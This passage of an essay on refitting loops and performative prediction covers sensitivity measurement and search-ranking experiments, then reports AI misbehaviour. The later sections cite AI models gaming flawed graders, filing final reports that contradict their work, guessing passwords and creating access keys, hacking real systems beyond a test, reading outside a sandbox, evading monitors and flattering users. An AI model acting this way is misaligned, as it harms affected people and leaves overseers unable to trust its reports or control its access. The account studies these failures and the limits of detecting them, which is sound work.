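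The experiment also shows that a loop can look more settled than it is, because a poorly trained attacker can make the defence seem to work. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they trained against, but the final attacker beat those versions too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

Later work on other systems has had mixed results. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), jointly training an attacking and a defending language model cut the success rate of one automated attack from 45% to 7% and of another from 62% to 25%. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) ran eight generations in which coding agents attacked and defended the software of simulated robots. In the fifth and sixth generations of a walking-robot test, the attackers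 began targeting the new defence itself. Some defences recovered and others kept failing, but each type of robot had only one run.

### How far the comparison carries over

The game xy is a reasonable model of self-defeating feedback, such as refitting to remove an exploit, even though the interaction between the developers and the policy is not zero-sum. It does not model self-fulfilling feedback.

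Opposed payoffs matter more for where the loop can settle. A reward model's loss is its prediction error, so its developers lose nothing when a policy earns a high score for good answers. If the reward model is accurate, both sides can do well, whereas in Go one side has to lose. But a proxy-reward loop is not zero-sum, so the guarantee for any positive temperature does not cover it.

GANs also use a different update schedule. They usually alternate a few small updates on each side, and the convergence proofs rely on small steps. The long policy runs between refits in Wolf and colleagues' experiment are closer to full responses. In the game xy with γ = τ = 0.5, switching from small alternating updates to full responses is enough on its own to turn convergence into divergence.

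Developers of a language model can also restrain the policy they train, whereas a deployed Go program may face attackers that its developers don't control. But a retraining loop that converges with a restrained policy has only been tested against that policy. If the developers later train a stronger policy on the same reward model, it may find flaws that the restrained one missed, just as the fresh attacker found flaws in the Go program after nine rounds of defence.

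## Measuring sensitivity in deployed systems

In a small game, researchers can calculate how sharply each player responds. For a deployed model, they have to measure it. The obvious way is to deploy two models, compare the data that follow, and divide the shift in the data by the change in the model:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′))/‖θ − θ′‖

Sensitivity, ε, is the highest value of this ratio over all pairs of models, so a measured ratio gives only a lower bound on ε. Tests can show that a retraining loop violates the theorem's condition, ε < γ/β, but no finite number of tests can show that the loop satisfies it.

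### Jumps between the tested models

In the threshold example, where the outcome is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 otherwise, no finite ε exists. The measured ratio depends entirely on which models the developer compares.

| Models compared | Shift in the data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.499 and 0.501 | 1 | 500 |

A developer who tried only 0.1 and 0.4 would conclude that the model has no effect on the outcome.

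If two models produce different data, the developer can search for a jump by deploying the model halfway between them. The total shift in the data is at most the sum of the shifts across the two halves, so at least one half has a ratio of data shift to model change as high as the original pair's. If the developer keeps halving the interval with the higher ratio, the ratio levels off when the response is smooth but doubles each time when there is a single jump. Starting from models at 0.1 and 0.9, ten halvings around a jump raise the ratio from 1.25 to 1,280. A bank that deploys one model a month would need ten months to do this. The search also misses any behaviour that appears and disappears between two tested models.

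Models with many parameters are harder to test, because comparing two deployments tests only one direction of change. If the data respond to just one of 100 weights, changing all the weights at random typically gives a ratio of about a tenth of ε.

### Noise, delay and drift

With finite samples, the measured ratio can also be too high. In the earlier section on jumps, the evenly spread applicants' scores shift by about 0.004 when the bank raises its cutoff from 0.60 to 0.61. Two random samples of 10,000 of these applicants facing the *same* cutoff are about 0.0044 apart in earth mover's distance. Chance alone therefore produces a ratio of 0.44 for cutoffs 0.01 apart, slightly more than the true sensitivity of 0.4, and a ratio of 4.4 for cutoffs 0.001 apart. A developer who compares increasingly similar models would see the ratio climb whether or not there is a jump. To keep the noise in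 the ratio constant, the developer needs 100 times as many records for each tenfold reduction in the gap between cutoffs.

It is sensible to compare two samples from the same model first and count only the distance above that baseline. With ten features, however, halving the baseline takes about 1,000 times as many records. Comparing averages needs far fewer records, since halving the error takes only four times as many. A change in the average also never exceeds the earth mover's distance. But averages miss some shifts completely, such as when half the applicants raise a feature and the other half lower it by the same amount.

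Slow reactions make the ratio too low, and the memoryless distribution map leaves them out. If 10% of the borrowers who have not yet adjusted do so each month, only 27% of the eventual response is visible after three months, and 72% after a year.

Waiting longer gives other causes more time to change the data. Suppose the two models are 0.1 apart and the economy moves the data by 0.02 a month. This drift can add 0.6 to the ratio after three months and 2.4 after a year.

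Deploying both models at once, each to a random half of the applicants, removes the drift from the comparison because both halves experience the same economic conditions. But applicants who don't know which model they face will respond to the mix of the two, and those who do know may share what they learn. Random assignment works best when people react to something they see immediately, such as a page of search results.

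### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a related measure that does not require a distance between models. A firm's performative power, P, is the most that it could move its participants' data by any single change to its system:

P = the maximum over possible changes f of the average distance between z and z_f

Here z is a participant's current data and z_f is what their data would be after the change. For a navigation service, P could measure how much the service can alter traffic by changing its published predictions.

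The data under any two models are at most 2P apart, because each is within P of the current data. The best fit moves at most β/γ times as far as the data, so any two refitted models are at most 2Pβ/γ apart. With P = 0.01 and β/γ = 2, they are at most 0.04 apart. Refitting might still cycle forever if the response jumps, but the swings would be small, which may matter more to a developer than strict convergence.

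Since P is also a maximum, experiments can only bound it from below. An upper bound requires knowledge of the participants. For instance, if no participant would raise their score by more than 0.2 to be accepted, no cutoff can move the average score by more than 0.2. Competition also lowers P. In a model by Hardt and colleagues, P can fall to zero with only two firms if their services are perfect substitutes.

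A lower bound for search advertising comes from an earlier study that compared the top two slots. Showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per view, or 21% of the second slot's click rate.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the effect for ordinary search results with a randomised experiment. A browser extension randomly rearranged the results of each search before the page appeared. Over five months, 85 participants produced 45,625 usable clicks, almost all of them on Google, excluding each participant's first four days, when awareness of the experiment might have affected their behaviour. Swapping the top two results cut the top result's share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and swapping the first and third cut it by 27 percentage points. On pages with a shopping box, moving the top result down one place, combined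 with the presence of advertisements and boxes, reduced its clicks by 66%.

The experiment assumes that how one search's results are arranged does not affect how people behave in later searches, so Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt kept the changes small. (The European Commission had to stop a similar experiment on Bing after a week because the results had become noticeably worse.) The experiment therefore measures only the immediate effect, leaving out users who would gradually lose trust in a search engine and websites that would rewrite their pages to regain a lost position.

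Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. A search engine that refitted its ranking to clicks would therefore barely change any of the tested orders, so all of them were close to stable. Users' clicks respond strongly to the ranking but reinforce it, which produces several stable points instead of a cycle.

A ranking also changes in jumps, because a tiny change in two scores can reverse their order. Averaging over searches can smooth this out. Suppose the top two scores are within 0.01 of each other in 1% of searches. Changing the difference between the scores by 0.01 then reverses at most 1% of the rankings and moves about 0.0019 clicks per search, which is only 0.19 times the change in the score difference.

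### Fitting a formula to the response

A developer can also assume a formula for the distribution map and estimate its parameters, instead of testing pairs of models. Miller and colleagues do this for maps in which every record is the sum of a base record, which the model does not affect, and a shift μθ. They deploy many random models, estimate μ by least squares, and then deploy θ = 0 to collect base records. When the model has one parameter, |μ| is the sensitivity. The developer can also use the fitted map to simulate the data for any model and search for the performative optimum offline.

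With d parameters, using the formula takes on the order of d/Δ records to reach a loss within Δ of the optimum, compared with d²/Δ² for a search that only observes the loss of each deployed model. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.01, that is 1,000 records versus a million, ignoring constants. On the simulated lender with a small ε, a few thousand records were enough with the formula, while the search without it had not fully converged after a million. But the simulated applicants all shift their features by −εθ, so the assumed formula was exactly right.

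If the formula is wrong, the estimate can be badly misleading. Suppose the data equal ½ when θ is negative and −½ otherwise, and the developer draws test models from a standard normal distribution. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of about −0.4. Under squared loss, a sensitivity of 0.4 would guarantee fast convergence, yet refitting from θ = ½ alternates between −½ and ½ forever. A plot of the errors would reveal the problem, because the line passes through zero and the data are never zero, but noisy records could obscure it.

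Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest using surveys or experiments on individuals to estimate people's responses without deploying any new model. If people game the model only when acceptance is worth the effort, the only applicants who matter are those for whom crossing the cutoff could be worthwhile. When these are 20% of the population, the developer has to observe only 4% as many responses as it otherwise would. However, the guarantee assumes that the data change gradually with the model, which is the property in question.

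Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) make a similar assumption in their work on confidence intervals, *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*. They prove that when a developer refits on samples of N records, each refitted model is approximately normally distributed around the one that unlimited data would give. Errors carry over from earlier rounds, so for a linear response with slope s, the variance eventually reaches 1/(1 − s²) times that of a single refit, which is 1.3 times at s = 0.5 and 5.3 times at s = 0.9.

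The proof requires the contraction factor to be below one. The resulting interval measures how precisely the data locate a stable point if the convergence condition holds, so it cannot be evidence that the condition holds. Zhang and colleagues also give an interval for the performative optimum, but it is centred on the optimum for the best-fitting formula. If that formula is wrong, more data narrow the interval without moving it to the true optimum.

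A developer who mainly wants to know whether a loop settles can check that more directly by dividing the size of each refit's move by the size of the previous one. In the earlier example with s = −0.9, the moves are 1, −0.9 and 0.81, so the ratio is 0.9. This ratio reflects the curvature of the loss and the direction of the feedback, both of which ε leaves out. But it covers only the models the loop has visited, and sampling noise eventually dominates as the moves shrink.

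### Crowds at cutoffs

Cutoffs provide some evidence about sensitivity from a single deployment. Perfect responders would cluster exactly at a cutoff and leave a gap below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues collect three real cases where researchers could look for this pattern.

| Score | Who could change it, and how | Jump at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| FICO credit score, cutoff of 620 | Borrowers, through their finances | None visible |
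| Yelp rating, rounded to half stars | Restaurants, through fake reviews | None significant |
| New York exam mark, before reform | Teachers, by adjusting marks | Yes |
| New York exam mark, after reform | Students, through their own work | None visible |

The FICO data date from 2003, when lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates. The scores ran from 300 to 850 with no apparent break. This is weaker evidence against gaming than it looks, because lenders may have used different cutoffs or considered other information, and either practice would spread out any cluster of borrowers just above a cutoff. Yelp rounds its ratings to half stars, so restaurants just below a threshold have a strong reason to add a few good reviews, since an extra half star can bring in many more customers.

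The exam results are more informative because the score and the stakes stayed much the same while teachers' control over the marks changed. Teachers could see that a student had narrowly failed and raise the mark to just above the cutoff. The jump at the cutoff disappeared after reforms to the grading procedure in 2012 largely removed that option. Students still had a strong incentive to pass, but they couldn't control their marks precisely enough by studying to land just above the cutoff.

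None of these cases provides a measurement of ε, because each describes the data under only one rule. Scores can crowd together even when sensitivity is low, as in the example of the evenly spread applicants. Sensitivity can also be high when the distribution is smooth. If every borrower raised their score by three points for each point the bank added to its cutoff, the sensitivity would be 3, but the scores could look smooth under every cutoff.

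### A jump that the decision-maker creates

Farina and Perdomo cite Wisconsin schools as an example of a discontinuous response. The jump there would come from the state's own rule, without pupils gaming the system. The Dropout Early Warning System predicted each pupil's chance of graduating on time and labelled pupils below about 75.5% as high-risk. The state advised schools to help these pupils first. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state did not prescribe what schools should do, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did.

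With a cutoff rule like this, researchers can measure a response without deploying a second model. Pupils just above and just below the cutoff are almost identical apart from the label, so the difference in their graduation rates estimates the label's effect. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared 1,888 pupils close to the cutoff and estimated that the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. That interval includes both a substantial increase and no effect, so the example is less firmly established than Farina and Perdomo's use of it suggests.

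Even if a jump of this size is real, it implies a low sensitivity for the whole population. The comparison covers pupils within 0.01 of the cutoff on either side, roughly 1% of the 215,000 in the study. Lowering the cutoff by 0.01 would remove the label from about half of them. If the label raises their graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points, the overall rate would fall by about 0.02 percentage points. Dividing that change by the change in the cutoff gives a ratio of about 0.02. At the upper end of the confidence interval, the ratio would be only about 0.06.

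The system also shows how long feedback can take. Its eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on data from pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because the graduation outcomes of later pupils were not yet known. Four other eighth-grade models had come into use in the meantime, and the training data did not yet reflect any of their effects on the pupils they scored.

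### Responders with better information and control

People's responses to a decision rule depend on what they know about it and how directly they can change the data it uses. In a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues, participants who were not told the rule responded even more erratically than those who were, and Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that the uninformed participants often did not move in the right direction. On the New York exams, scores bunched at the cutoff only while people could set the mark directly.

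A policy in training has both advantages. It receives a score for every output it tries, and training directly adjusts how likely each output is. The human cases therefore probably understate how abruptly such a policy can respond. We can't use them to estimate by how much, because none of them compares responses to two slightly different rules. They also describe large populations, in which jumps by individuals can average out more easily than the jumps of a single policy.

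The sensitivity of a trained policy is much easier to measure than that of a population. When developers train copies of the policy on two slightly different rewards, the economy does not change between runs, and no borrower is subject to an experimental credit model. Training results vary by chance, but developers can repeat the experiment as often as they can afford to.

Suppose the developers add a bonus of 0.1 to the score of every answer with a certain feature, and an exploit goes from 5% of outputs to 30%. The total variation distance between the two policies is then at least 0.25, so the sensitivity is at least 2.5 per unit of score. If they also train with a KL penalty whose coefficient is 0.04, and training reaches the optimum, the bound from the earlier section limits the sensitivity to 1/(2 × 0.04) = 12.5. The sensitivity would then lie between 2.5 and 12.5. A bank has no comparable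 upper limit for its borrowers. The lower figure applies only to the policy the developers tested, and a later policy that starts with more options or trains for longer could respond more sharply.

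## Refitting loops in operation

Few developers measure how sharply people or policies respond to their models, and many seem to retrain successfully without doing so. Email providers have retrained spam filters against senders who keep changing their messages for more than two decades, and email is still usable. Lenders in Nairobi keep refitting their credit models as customers adapt.

Such systems don't meet the conditions of the convergence theorem. Their losses are often not strongly convex, their cutoffs can make individual responses jump, and nobody has checked the sensitivity bound for every pair of models. But a loop can converge without meeting those conditions, as the simulated lender's did. If working systems routinely violate a condition, a violation is poor evidence that a system will fail. This is the best argument for not worrying about the worst case, though its strength depends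 on what counts as a working loop.

### Three meanings of "works"

A loop might work in the sense that its parameters stop changing, its average error stays within limits, or its worst error stays tolerable. The convergence theorem guarantees only that the parameters stop changing.

A spam filter's average error can stay limited even if its parameters never stop changing. Suppose that every ten days spammers find a new wording that gets half of their messages through. The provider needs one day to collect examples and refit the filter, which then misses 1% of spam until the next new wording. Over the ten days, the filter misses 5.9% of spam on average.

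Fast refitting keeps the error low in this example. If refitting took five days, the filter would miss 25.5%. If spammers found a new wording every day, each refit would deal with yesterday's wording and the filter would always miss half. Damping, which helps some loops converge, would make this filter worse by slowing its reaction.

The average also doesn't show how bad the worst error is, so two filters with the same miss rate can differ greatly in the harm they allow. Most missed spam wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, but one forged invoice that an accountant pays could cost a company more than all the other missed messages together.

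### Cheating across generations of Claude

AI developers run a similar loop when they repair or remove training environments that rewarded exploits and then train the next version. Each environment consists of a task and a way of grading it. Developers' records can show whether exploitation stays under control, but it hasn't disappeared. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models tested exploit flawed task specifications, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases how often they do so.

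The most useful records compare successive models on the same tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, makes this comparison for Claude models going back to Opus 4.6. Automated classifiers screened episodes from each model's training.

| Behaviour in training | Environments compared | Earlier models | Mythos 5.1 |
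|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned reward | A large family of coding tasks | 0.12% to 0.44% | 0.06% |
| Attempts to cheat | Shared with the most recent models | Up to about 28% | About 20% |
| Final report contradicts the work done | Shared with the earliest models | 0.59% and 0.46% for the first two, then 0.16% to 0.30% | 0.18% |
| Misuse of credentials | A fixed older set | Below 0.01% | None flagged |

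False reports fell sharply after the first two models and then levelled off. Rewarded cheating was lowest in the newest model and stayed roughly stable during training, without the sudden onsets seen in experiments with deliberately flawed tests. Even so, a rate of 0.06% means 600 rewarded cheats per million episodes. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, also did better than its predecessors on impossible coding problems, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of that model's system card. It still hacked 37.5% of them, or 20% when the prompt told it not to.

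With newer environments included, Mythos 5.1 misused or searched for credentials in 0.43% of episodes over its full training mix, compared with none on the older set. This figure includes attempts the model abandoned. In some tasks, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface and started at a login screen, but the prompt gave no password. The grading still rewarded the model for getting past the screen, so it learned to guess common passwords and, in more extreme cases, to create new access keys.

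Anthropic noticed this by reading transcripts early in the run, then built a separate test with login screens. Every production Claude model tried to guess the credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious hacks in about 20% of runs. Its hacking rate on other unfamiliar computer tasks was about 15%.

A later audit of all the computer-use environments found that about half either rewarded hacking or made it possible. Anthropic temporarily removed those environments from future training runs, added others that discourage hacking, and put more computation into testing new environments before use.

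The next version, Fable 5.2, cheated less on at least one outside test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that, in an environment with an obvious shortcut, the cheating rate fell from 57% for Fable 5.1 to 34% for Fable 5.2. With a line added to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rates were 53% and 7%. The improvement was therefore 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it. A developer whose tests are easy for the model to recognise could overestimate the improvement by a factor of two.

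In some runs, Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers its solution used. They differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference mattered to the result. The account was so plausible that peralice at first suspected the graders of raising false alarms. These results are tentative because they come from a few days' work, but they fit the pattern in the system card, where exploitation becomes less common on familiar tasks and appears in new ones, as with KataGo's old and new attackers.

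These records support the claim that average error stays within limits in the environments Anthropic had already examined. They don't show that the loop has converged, because nobody has published the distance between successive graders or policies, and the mix of environments changes with every version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows how a loop can fail while its measurements look good. The company finished rolling out an update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what had changed.

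The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy.

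Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, and that procedure can fail when a responder is near a tie between two answers. Suppose a policy uses the logistic rule, with a temperature of 0.05, to choose between a candid answer and a flattering one, and the flattering answer's reward starts 0.3 lower. Three adjustments each raise its reward by 0.12.

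| Adjustments applied | Flattery's lead in reward | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | 0.2% |
| Any one | −0.18 | 2.7% |
| Any two | −0.06 | 23% |
| All three | 0.06 | 77% |

A test of each adjustment alone would find almost no flattery. This is only one possible explanation for what happened to GPT-4o. OpenAI's account doesn't give rates of sycophancy before and after the update, so we can't tell whether the response was steep or gradual, let alone estimate ε.

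The checks before launch did not catch the problem. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and launched it.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

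The correction came from outside the loop. More training on the same ratings would probably not have removed the flattery, because those ratings had helped reward it. A more agreeable model might also have attracted users who want agreement, and their ratings would then have favoured even more of it. OpenAI stopped the process too early to show whether this would have happened.

OpenAI could roll back quickly because it had kept an earlier model that it considered acceptable. The convergence theorem does not account for this practical advantage. Keeping an earlier model limits how long a bad version stays in use, but not how many people it reaches in the meantime. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, so a change to the default model can affect more people in a day than a bank serves in years.

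Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. The loop had been working by its own measurements, but judged by how the model treated people, its error was outside acceptable limits for several days.

### The worst error

The strongest evidence on the worst error comes from security tests in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

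In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests built by an outside company. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training found no further case of similar severity.

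Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, and 9 runs out of 43 is about one in five. The two figures count different incidents, but together they show that an overall average is a poor guide to how a model behaves in a particular setting. A model can behave well almost everywhere and still behave badly in a fifth of the runs where it has strong hacking skills, an open connection and a narrow goal.

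Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these failures to poor operational security, along with motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. They were not failures of refitting as such, but a loop that removes exploits should reduce that willingness, and it was still present after several generations of repairs.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that both companies temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after their agents acted without authorisation on the internet. Companies under commercial pressure would be unlikely to pause training if they were confident that the worst error was tolerable. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

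Some new findings were less serious. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website or bypassed a token or fee requirement for accessing data. The company judged the practical impact minimal. The recorded harm has been limited so far, partly because of where the models happened to be running and who noticed.

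### Stronger responders and missing failures

A long record of successful refitting also has a weakness as evidence, because it comes from loops with less capable responders. Spammers and borrowers get much less feedback than a policy in training, and each new generation of policies can find exploits that the last one could not.

The flawed computer-use environments are a direct example. Anthropic had tested them for exploits, but with older models that were not capable enough to find some of the hacks. It also had not rechecked the old environments after improving its methods. An environment could therefore have a clean record for several generations and then start rewarding an exploit without any change to its grader.

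Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on experience with earlier models to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones. One limitation it lists is that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Such a change would make past experience much less useful when a developer most needs it.

However, the checks also improve. Anthropic found that weaker models can discover more of the hacks that later models use if they get much more computation and suitable prompts. Rewarded cheating on the shared coding tasks was also lowest in a more capable model, so exploitation doesn't simply rise with capability. As with the spam filter, the outcome depends on whether the defenders keep pace, which Anthropic expects to get harder as models advance.

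The record omits failures that nobody detected, and some of the failures it includes were found only because someone looked again. All production Claude models guessed credentials at login screens, but Anthropic measured this only after noticing the problem while training Mythos 5.1. One of the four security incidents dates from January 2026 but went undetected until August or later, because the first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, left out the relevant set. After an outside tester caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, a second look showed that Fable 5 had already done the same.

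Comparisons between models also assume that the checks catch the same share of each model's cheating. The judge for rewarded cheating was Claude Opus 4.8, an older model than Mythos 5.1. If it caught 90% of a predecessor's cheating but only 45% of Mythos 5.1's, the measured rate could fall from 0.12% to 0.06% with no change in the actual rate. There is no direct evidence of such a gap, but in some evaluations Mythos 5.1 was better than every other model tested at evading monitors during a covert task.

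Models that recognise a test make the problem worse. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that internal readouts linked awareness of being tested to a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The size and direction of the effect on behaviour are unclear. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

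Even with perfect detection, finding rare failures takes very large tests. If a model does something dangerous once in 3,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 72% chance of missing it. After 10,000 runs without a failure, a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000 is still consistent with the results at the 95% confidence level. That upper limit applies only to the model and conditions tested, and the next refit changes the model.
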